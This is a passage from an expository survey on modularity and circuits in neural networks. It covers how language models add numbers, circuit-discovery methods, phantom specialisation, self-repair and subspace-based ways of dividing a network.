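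Engineers can also encourage separation directly. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a training method that sends each input to a few groups of neurons and encourages different inputs to use different groups. The groups came to specialise in particular classes of input, with little loss of accuracy.

Sparsity doesn't seem to be necessary, however. In the 2019 experiment, L1 penalties on weights or activity had much less effect on the number of clusters than the activation function did. This need not contradict Shi and colleagues, who measured the specialisation of weights rather than units. Han and colleagues also note that a language model's training objective doesn't penalise the number of active neurons, yet their models developed some specialisation by domain. Saving energy, a popular explanation for specialised regions in the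 brain, therefore can't explain specialisation in these models. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, but this resembles the L2 penalty, which had much less effect than L1.

### Spare capacity and the order of training

Networks may share parts between tasks because they are short of space. Csordás and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each shuffle and reused the later layers. Instead, it mostly used fresh weights for each new task and began to share weights only when it ran out of unused ones.

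Driscoll and colleagues found the opposite. Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared their motifs, so spare capacity allows a network to learn the same operation twice but doesn't force it to. Differences between the two experiments could explain the results. Driscoll's tasks used the same inputs and outputs and were learned together, whereas the digit-recognition network learned one task at a time, with its inputs arranged differently for each.

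Learning tasks in sequence can also make them share more of the network. Yang and colleagues trained some networks on one task after another, using a method that protects the weights most important for earlier tasks. For the two tasks that involved choosing a stimulus in one channel and ignoring the other, most units now served both tasks instead of forming separate groups. This result may differ from that of the digit experiment because the methods differed in how strictly they protected old weights and how easily new tasks could use them. A language model learns grammar and arithmetic together from mixed text, but usually learns to refuse requests in a later stage of training, so refusal might depend more on existing parts than a skill learned from the start would.

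### When to expect each result

A network is most likely to develop separate parts for two tasks when it learns them together, has enough capacity for both, and would perform worse if they shared weights. Separation is also more likely when the tasks have separate inputs and outputs, even if they require the same operation. A penalty that removes weak connections makes separation more likely too. Whether single neurons show the separation depends partly on the activation function and on which combinations of values occur in the training data.

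Tasks are most likely to share parts of a network when they have a step in common and the information for that step arrives in the same place and format. Sharing is more likely in early layers when tasks take the same kind of input, and in late layers when they give the same kind of answer. Most pairs of tasks meet some of the conditions for sharing and some for separation, so partial sharing is a better default assumption than full sharing or full separation. For example, if a language model can both add and compare two prices, we should expect it to use the same parts to read the prices, but probably different parts to add and compare them. We should expect it to use one mechanism to add prices from a table and prices from a sentence only if it can convert both to the same format.

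## Can a single task be carried out by several mechanisms?

A network may use several processes at once even for a single sum in a single format. If it does, inferring one mechanism from two behaviours that look the same is no more reliable than inferring two mechanisms from behaviours that look different. Arithmetic is a convenient test because a right answer is easy to recognise and can be reached in many ways.

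### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes "36 + 59 =". They trained a second network to re-express the output of the model's MLP blocks as features, then followed each feature's influence on later ones. They found two parallel paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. This works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

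To test this account, the researchers suppressed features on each path. When they suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path shut down, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for rough size left the last-digit path alone. But suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, so the account is incomplete. The model's own explanation did not match the mechanism, since it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

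The two paths can be modified separately, so they are distinct modules by Sternberg's criterion. But neither path can produce 95 alone, whereas either copying or subtraction alone could produce the correct echo of 18 − 12 = 6. Exact addition is therefore better described as one mechanism with two parts. The paths would be separate mechanisms for questions that can be answered using only one of them. A model could rely on the last-digit path to say whether 36 + 59 is odd, and on the size path to say whether it is more than 80.

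The model also uses the last-digit path outside explicit sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

### A bag of heuristics

A model's method for doing arithmetic can also have far more than two parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models on problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network build up the answer there. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness.

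Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, or to a first number of a certain size. No single rule is enough to produce the answer to 226 − 68, but many neurons each add a little to the logit of the answer, 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule and call the collection a "bag of heuristics". A match required only a 60 per cent overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and those the rule covers, so some neurons may follow their rules loosely.

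Disabling all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Other rules evidently made up for much of the loss. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the rules that applied to a particular problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

Researchers disagree about whether this combination is one mechanism or several. Nikankin and colleagues call it "the mechanism", while Rai and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that models use several mechanisms for one task. Both descriptions fit the data. Every problem goes through the same heads and blocks, which add up contributions in the same way, but two subtraction problems can depend on largely different sets of rules. Describing a single mechanism is enough to explain how the model subtracts in general, but predicting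 which problems it will get wrong after particular damage requires knowing the individual rules.

### Clocks and pizzas

The heuristics belong to one model, but networks trained separately on the same task may each find their own method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Their networks added modulo 59, and those that got every sum right seemed to use different algorithms.

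The two main algorithms both start by placing the numbers around a circle. With *p* numbers, the number *a* becomes the point

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

and *k* sets the order of the numbers around the circle. An ordinary clock has *p* = 12 and *k* = 1.

The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which requires only averaging. On a clock face, the midpoint of 11 and 1 lies just below the 12, and the midpoint of 8 and 4 lies above the 6. Both pairs add up to 12, and every pair that does so has its midpoint on the line from 12 to 6. The network therefore has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, or which slice of the pizza contains it. The scores for a possible answer *c* are:

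*clock score* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

*pizza score* = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer, except that the pizza score is 0 if the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. For sums equal to 12, the clock algorithm always gives the right answer a score of 1. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.87 for 11 + 1, 0.5 for 10 + 2, and 0 for 9 + 3, because the midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle.

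A network can compensate for the pairs of numbers that one circle handles poorly by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent. The network was running the same algorithm in parallel on each circle.

Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while networks whose attention heads gave every position the same weight tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between these extremes, and the results suggest that some are hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas. Such a hybrid would be a good example of one network using two mechanisms for the same task.

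Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, deny that there are two algorithms. They grouped the neurons by the circle they respond to and examined the inputs to each group. In Zhong and colleagues' own clock network, these inputs formed a filled disc, as midpoints would, and looked almost the same as in the pizza network. The clock network's neurons were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to distinguish pizza networks. They found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one procedure in both kinds of network. Each group of neurons favours answers at roughly regular intervals, and the network combines the groups' contributions.

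The original networks still differ in their outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. However, a shared disc in an early layer suggests that the networks diverge later and less completely than two separate algorithms would.

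In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. On a helix that turns once every ten numbers, a point's height gives the number's size and its angle gives the last digit. The two paths for 36 + 59 could therefore be two aspects of one helix. However, this would not explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with particular digits.

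### One circuit for two tasks

A standard circuit search would probably miss such variety, because it averages each edge's score over the whole dataset and returns a single circuit. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5 per cent of edges.

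| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits hardly work on each other's task, but the mixed circuit works on both because the search had joined two circuits together. The faithfulness scores did not reveal this, but the mixed circuit's edges show it: 28 per cent were in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither.

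The mixture does not have to be even. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts for indirect object identification (IOI) with prompts for completing a repeated sequence. When IOI prompts made up only 30 per cent of the data, the mixed circuit reached 88 per cent of the IOI circuit's faithfulness on IOI. But with the cruder method EAP, the pattern appeared in only seven of nine pairs of tasks. In one exception, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding mostly captured addition, scoring 0.71 on that task and 0.08 on entity binding.

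### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues tested whether an ordinary dataset built for one task could contain the same kind of hidden mixture. They made 32 variants across four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of word involved. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on comparable variants of the same task, in up to three models. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did as well as the target variant's own circuit, allowing for noise in the test prompts.

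| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. But 101 of those pairs came from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect it. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred in both directions, 16 in one and 4 in neither.

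Rai and colleagues regard the seven two-way failures as their strongest evidence that variants of one task can use different mechanisms. Three, one in each of the three models, come from replacing names such as Mary and John in the IOI prompts with "Person X" and "Person Y". Three more are between the last of eight boxes in entity binding and an earlier box. The seventh is between an IOI variant with three people and one with an extra sentence.

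These failures are much milder than those between tasks. The transferred circuits still had faithfulness between 0.39 and 0.96, and some fell short of the target's own circuit by barely more than the noise. Circuits for different variants had a Jaccard overlap between 0.30 and 0.48, compared with 0.58 for two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data. This is far above the overlap for random sets of edges. The variants therefore seem to share a good deal of machinery, and even the parts that differ may do the same computation.

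In entity binding, the mechanism also seems to change gradually. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, circuits for neighbouring boxes overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76. The overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first box and the eighth, and transfer weakened too. As with the continuous map in the visual cortex, there is no obvious boundary between the first box's mechanism and the eighth's.

### What one-way transfer can mean

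Most pairs transferred in only one direction, and Rai and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that one mechanism includes the other. Llama's circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but its circuit for adding two did not work for three. We would expect this if adding three numbers requires everything that adding two does, plus something more.

The other explanation is that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap. Suppose that one variant depends equally on parts X and Y, while a second gets 95 per cent of its performance from Y and 5 per cent from Z. The circuit containing X and Y would score 0.95 on the second variant, which could count as successful transfer, but the circuit containing Y and Z would score only 0.5 on the first. These results look the same as if one mechanism included the other, though neither does. The amount of overlap doesn't distinguish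 the two cases, since the median was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. A researcher could test for inclusion by disabling Z in the full network. If the mechanism made of X and Y included the other, performance on the second variant should not fall.

Some one-way transfers may occur simply because the search found a poor circuit for one variant. In Qwen, the circuit for entity binding with three boxes had a faithfulness of only 0.41 on three-box prompts and 0.44 on eight-box prompts. The eight-box circuit scored 1.55 on the three-box prompts and 1.06 on the eight-box prompts. This counts as one-way transfer, but the three-box circuit explains less than half of the behaviour it came from, so it is weak evidence of what the three-box mechanism includes. Comparing circuits of equal size does not rule out this problem, since these two had the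 same number of edges.

### Grouping examples before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before looking for circuits, an approach they call data-driven circuit discovery. They first use EAP-IG to score every edge separately for each example. For each example, they keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score, compress this pattern into 20 numbers, and use a clustering algorithm to group examples with similar patterns. They then run an ordinary circuit search on each group, so that the search no longer averages over examples that depend on different edges.

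The method separated whole tasks well. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, it produced seven groups, and none contained examples of both tasks. The circuits from the sequence groups had almost no faithfulness on nearly all IOI examples. But the seven groups do not necessarily correspond to seven mechanisms. The three sequence groups did not match the three variants of that task, and the circuit from a group of mostly IOI prompts with letters did not work best on such prompts.

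Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses. The scores are estimates of each edge's effect, and a clustering algorithm will divide examples into groups whether or not their mechanisms differ. The number of groups also depends on the researchers' choices. When they divided variants of a single task, they set the number of groups in advance to match the number of variants, because their automatic criterion produced too many groups.

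The method tests a grouping by checking whether each group's circuit works on some examples and fails on others, then comparing the result with circuits from random groups. For the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, the clustering mostly separated the variants, and in four pairs different circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups showed a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups, so the method is least reliable where mechanisms overlap most.

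## Can a single mechanism appear as several circuits?

A circuit search can return different circuits for the same computation, so researchers who compare two behaviours by their circuits may count two mechanisms where there is only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for this error in the copying task, where a model continues A B C D … A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training text, which should not affect how a model copies.

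### Copying common and rare words

Each prompt contained a sequence of five tokens, a target token, ten distractors and then the first five tokens again. Four conditions each drew their tokens from a different frequency band, with similar word lengths in each. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using fresh tokens each time, which produced 75 circuits.

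The circuits initially looked specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. Circuits for rarer tokens were also bigger in all but the smallest model, and they transferred better. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens were correct on 92.1 per cent of prompts with more common tokens, while circuits for more common tokens were correct on only 71.7 per cent of prompts with rarer tokens.

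If the edges found in only one band were specialised for that band, adding them should raise accuracy mainly there. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by starting from the edges common to all five conditions and adding the edges unique to one. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the edges' own band. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 3 points. The researchers call this "phantom specialisation", meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute.

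The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. But in every model above 70 million weights, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap. Nearly all the heads best suited to copying were in the shared part.

When two edges can do the same job, a small difference in the prompts may determine which one ACDC keeps. Repeated runs on a single band support this. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit did about as well on the other runs' test prompts as on its own.

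Tests that keep every outgoing edge of the selected components hide this variation. In the largest model, these tests raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all conditions from about 12 to about 97 per cent, which would make those edges look like a nearly complete circuit.

The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts in different bands. Models with more than 70 million weights then gave the answer to the prompt the state came from at least 94 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the swaps worked best in or near the last layers, where the state may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms that write their answers in the same format would also produce this result.

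The edges' own band kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method, because it vanished when they set activations to zero. However, zero ablation left the circuits in the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare. When they used average activations instead, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. Weak specialisation therefore remains possible.

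They admit other limits. They studied one family of models and varied only token frequency. ACDC also keeps or drops each edge at all text positions at once, so the study could not detect specialisation by position or by feature within a component. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results on transfer, but the circuits for rarer words were not consistently bigger.

### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

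The copying result would mean little if the same tests never found a difference, but they found one in most of the control networks. These were ten four-layer transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating attention heads harmed copying but not memory, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse.

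Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. The control does not cover the harder case of two mechanisms that both run through attention heads in a large pretrained model.

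### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

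The researchers then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. Either label is acceptable as long as the later neurons can be labelled to fit. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, and about 45,500 in total.

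They also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR can be computed in several ways, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They took two candidate algorithms, looked for neurons that could represent each one's intermediate steps, and ran interchange tests on those neurons. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Passing an interchange test therefore doesn't show that a proposed algorithm is the only one that fits.

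These numbers show that the standard tests don't determine which explanation is correct, a problem Méloux and colleagues call non-identifiability. The network need not contain thousands of mechanisms, because a circuit with one idle edge added is counted as a separate circuit, and the OR and AND labels describe the same activations.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, so a language model that has to do many tasks may have fewer interpretations than its size suggests. But a larger network trained on realistic data, to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

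### When other parts take over

Ablation can change which parts produce a behaviour. When other parts make up for the loss, researchers call it self-repair. For example, GPT-2 small uses name mover heads for indirect object identification (IOI), and backup heads take over when the name movers are disabled. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing three name movers and eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

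An ordinary search misses backup heads because ablating them has no effect while the main heads are working. Suppose a main head contributes *P* to the answer and a backup contributes 1 − *P*. Normally *P* is 1, so the backup contributes nothing and ablating it changes nothing. Ablating the main head also changes nothing, because the backup then contributes 1. The answer changes only when both are ablated. Gong and colleagues therefore rank each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed. This ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score taken from the intact model. The method requires researchers to know the main heads first.

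Self-repair violates one of the assumptions behind double dissociation, that undamaged components keep working as before. Suppose tasks A and B both use two sets of heads, X and Y. If X has a backup only for A, ablating X ruins B and spares A. If Y has a backup only for B, ablating Y ruins A and spares B. The result is a double dissociation, even though both tasks normally use both sets.

It is not clear that backups are really dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that they are counterweights, which already oppose the main parts in the intact model. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. Instead of deleting the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most, they turned it down in steps and measured how much a later part contributed to the verdict:

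*contribution* = *own* + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. *Own* is the part's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the signal. If *own* is 0.5 and γ is −2, the part contributes −1.5 normally and 0.5 when the signal is absent. The increase comes only from removing the part's negative response to the signal, though the part seems to be compensating for the signal's loss.

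Ahmad and colleagues found that later parts of the network responded roughly linearly to changes in the signal, whereas a backup that switches on would not respond until the signal fell far enough. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. If this interpretation is right, these seven heads belong to the ordinary mechanism and should not be counted as a second one. The other three heads may still be real backups, and the main evidence comes from a single task.

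### Circuits with almost nothing in common

Redundancy may be more widespread than backups suggest. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalised a circuit search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. For IOI in GPT-2, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each got every prompt right with all other edges set to zero. The two shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, rather than one mechanism and its backups.

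Their own results give two reasons for doubt. With those 11 edges alone, the model got over 90 per cent of the prompts right, so the circuits share a core that is enough for most prompts, which the overlap index doesn't show. Removing the first circuit from the model also lowered accuracy to 46 per cent, although 93 per cent of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent route, the model should still have been able to do the task.

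In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) challenges phantom specialisation more directly. He asked whether two competent auditors would give the same account of how GPT-2 small does IOI if they differed in defensible choices such as search method, ablation and measure. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4 per cent. About 48 per cent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 per cent in late ones.

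If these were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, Mahale argues, they should succeed on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 60 per cent of prompts. He corrected this for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.015, so the sets of prompts the circuits got right overlapped barely more than expected by chance.

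This contradicts any general claim that circuit searches return interchangeable circuits. It is weaker evidence against the copying result, because many of Mahale's circuits barely worked. A third had only ten edges, the smallest size, and these were right about 51 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing between two names. In the four larger copying models, by contrast, every circuit recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy.

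Low kappa is also ambiguous when circuits work well. Two circuits that each fail on a random 5 per cent of prompts agree 90.5 per cent of the time and have a kappa of 0. They may still succeed through the same computation and fail because of whatever each search left out. The same point weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' supporting results. Their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts, but circuits with accuracies between 88 and 96 per cent would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent even if their errors were unrelated. The main evidence for phantom specialisation is therefore what happened when they added edges from one band and tested them on another.

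Mahale acknowledges that he studied one model and one task, and that circuit size distorts his overall figures. When he compared only circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs still differed in their main group of layers.

### Are groups of causal neurons unique?

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested uniqueness on a smaller scale. He asked three small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the model first has to identify the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This usually changed the model's preferred answer from Scar to Simba. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

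A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. For some of the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the models were less confident, but only 4 of the 13 on which they were more confident.

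The link with confidence suggests that uniqueness depends partly on how much change the test requires. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for Scar by one unit. If the preference is just under 3 units, any three neurons will change the answer, and the group contains four separate sets of three. If it is just under 7 units, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. The neurons work in the same way in both cases, but the group seems to contain alternatives only in the first case. Yavuz's measurements roughly fit the assumption that the neurons' separate effects add up. Alternatives are not equally common on every input, even within one model, which limits what we can infer from Méloux and colleagues' finding.

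Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, and he tested at most 11 questions per model. His groups also contained only neurons he had selected in advance, so even if a group contains no separate alternatives, some may exist outside it.

### Three replies

One reply is to accept several explanations, because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, an explanation may need only to predict or control a network, and more than one can do that. This is enough for an engineer who wants to change a particular answer and has checked that the change succeeds, but it doesn't settle whether two behaviours share parts. If each behaviour has many acceptable circuits, one pair, with a circuit from each behaviour, may overlap heavily and another hardly at all. Chen and colleagues' two circuits for IOI overlap by 4.1 per cent, so a researcher who had found one for IOI and the other for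 a second task would probably have reported separate mechanisms.

Another reply is to require more of a circuit, such as that it be the smallest one that works. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked every pair of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and in five models that differed only in their random starting weights. They looked for heads that carry the answer in IOI, meaning that replacing their activations with those from another prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer. Exactly one pair was enough in each of the five models, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. A strict criterion can therefore single out one set of heads, at least in a small model.

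One successful example shows that some pair is enough, but proving that nothing smaller works requires ruling out every smaller set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes searches that can prove such limits on circuit size, although those with the strongest guarantees are the slowest. The minimum size also depends on how well a circuit must perform to count. Under a stricter requirement, the number of heads needed in one of He and colleagues' models went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy barely changed. The smallest circuit leaves out backups by design, so it can't fully explain what happens after damage. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different one.

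The third reply is to count mechanisms by transfer instead of structure, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. This gave the right answer in their control networks, and it can find differences within a single task, as it did for a few variants of IOI and entity binding. But Yavuz found a group of 12 neurons that transfers without carrying anything specific to the question. Setting these neurons to zero in a model answering questions about capital cities lowered its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, and the same neurons mattered for new questions. Yet replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question. A transfer test therefore needs this kind of replacement as a control. Without it, any part that every task requires will look like a shared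 mechanism.

Transfer also comes in degrees and can differ by direction, so it is hard to use for counting mechanisms. If passing required 90 per cent accuracy, the largest Pythia model's copying circuits for rarer tokens would pass on commoner tokens, but its circuits for commoner tokens would fail on rarer ones. Testing the added edges separately avoids much of this problem, because the result no longer depends on which circuit is bigger. This test shows whether the parts that differ between two circuits have different functions, which is easier to answer than how many mechanisms the model has in total.

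## Does the count of modules depend on how the network is divided?

Most circuit searches use heads, MLP blocks or neurons as their units because engineers build networks out of them. But training can produce functions that cross those boundaries, and two functions that share every neuron can still be separable.

In a layer of two neurons with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, behaviour A might depend on *h*₁ + *h*₂ and behaviour B on *h*₁ − *h*₂. If an input produces activations (3, 1), A is 4 and B is 2.

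| What we remove | Activations left | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| The direction (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| The direction (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |

To remove the direction (1, 1), we split (3, 1) into (2, 2), which lies along that direction, and (1, −1), which is at right angles to it, and keep only (1, −1). A researcher who ablates directions in this way will find a perfect double dissociation and report two modules, while one who ablates neurons will find that both neurons matter to both behaviours and report no modules.

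### Units, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues define three kinds of modularity, each of which includes the one before it and gives the researcher more freedom to redefine the units. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix *Q* and split the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. For unit-level modularity, *Q* may only reorder the neurons. For orthogonal modularity, it may rotate the space of activations, as in the example above. For linear modularity, it may be any invertible matrix that keeps within a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

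Linear maps can separate some behaviours that rotations cannot. Suppose instead that B is just *h*₁, which is 3. Removing the direction (1, 1) now changes B from 3 to 1, and no other rotation separates A from B. But we can describe the layer by the two quantities *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₁, set the sum to 0 and leave *h*₁ at 3. The activations become (3, −3), A is 0 and B is still 3. This works for any two weighted sums unless one is a multiple of the other, so linear modularity is guaranteed when two behaviours are such sums. The test is informative only when the behaviours depend on the activations in a more complicated way.

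Recurrent networks do, because their activity feeds back into itself. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks from the 2019 experiment by Yang and colleagues. They concentrated on two tasks that seem to have no computation in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They trained *Q* so that a simple readout could produce the right answers to each task from that task's block alone. They then ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, converted the result back into ordinary activations and measured accuracy on both tasks. The score is

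*double dissociation index* = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

with negative values counted as 0. If removing A's block lowers accuracy by 60 points on A and 5 on B, and removing B's block lowers it by 50 points on B and 10 on A, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

| How *Q* may divide the activations | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
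| By linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The units in the first row are those whose activity varied most with one task rather than the other. In the tanh network, even a search for a better assignment of units reached only 0.08. Rotations and linear maps separated the two tasks there, though less cleanly than in the softplus network. In the softplus column, the linear map found by the search scored slightly lower than the rotation, even though linear maps include all rotations. The search therefore missed a better linear map, so a low score may only mean that the search missed a good division.

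The paper also reports that image models separate content from style and that language models separate syntax from meaning. The evidence comes from retrieving nearest neighbours in each subspace, not from observing the models after ablation. In one image model, an image's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace. When *Q* could only reorder neurons, the ratio was 1.1. These results show that the two kinds of information can be read from different subspaces, but not that the model uses them separately.

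Another of the paper's experiments, in which networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report one or the other, shows why that matters. Saha and colleagues found a single direction that accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the motion evidence, and another that accounted for nearly as much of the variation in the colour evidence. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing larger subspaces of 15 dimensions, found by linear maps, did produce a double dissociation, with an index of about 0.28. Saha and colleagues call behavioural tests the natural next step for the image and language models.

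### Can a flexible search create the separation it finds?

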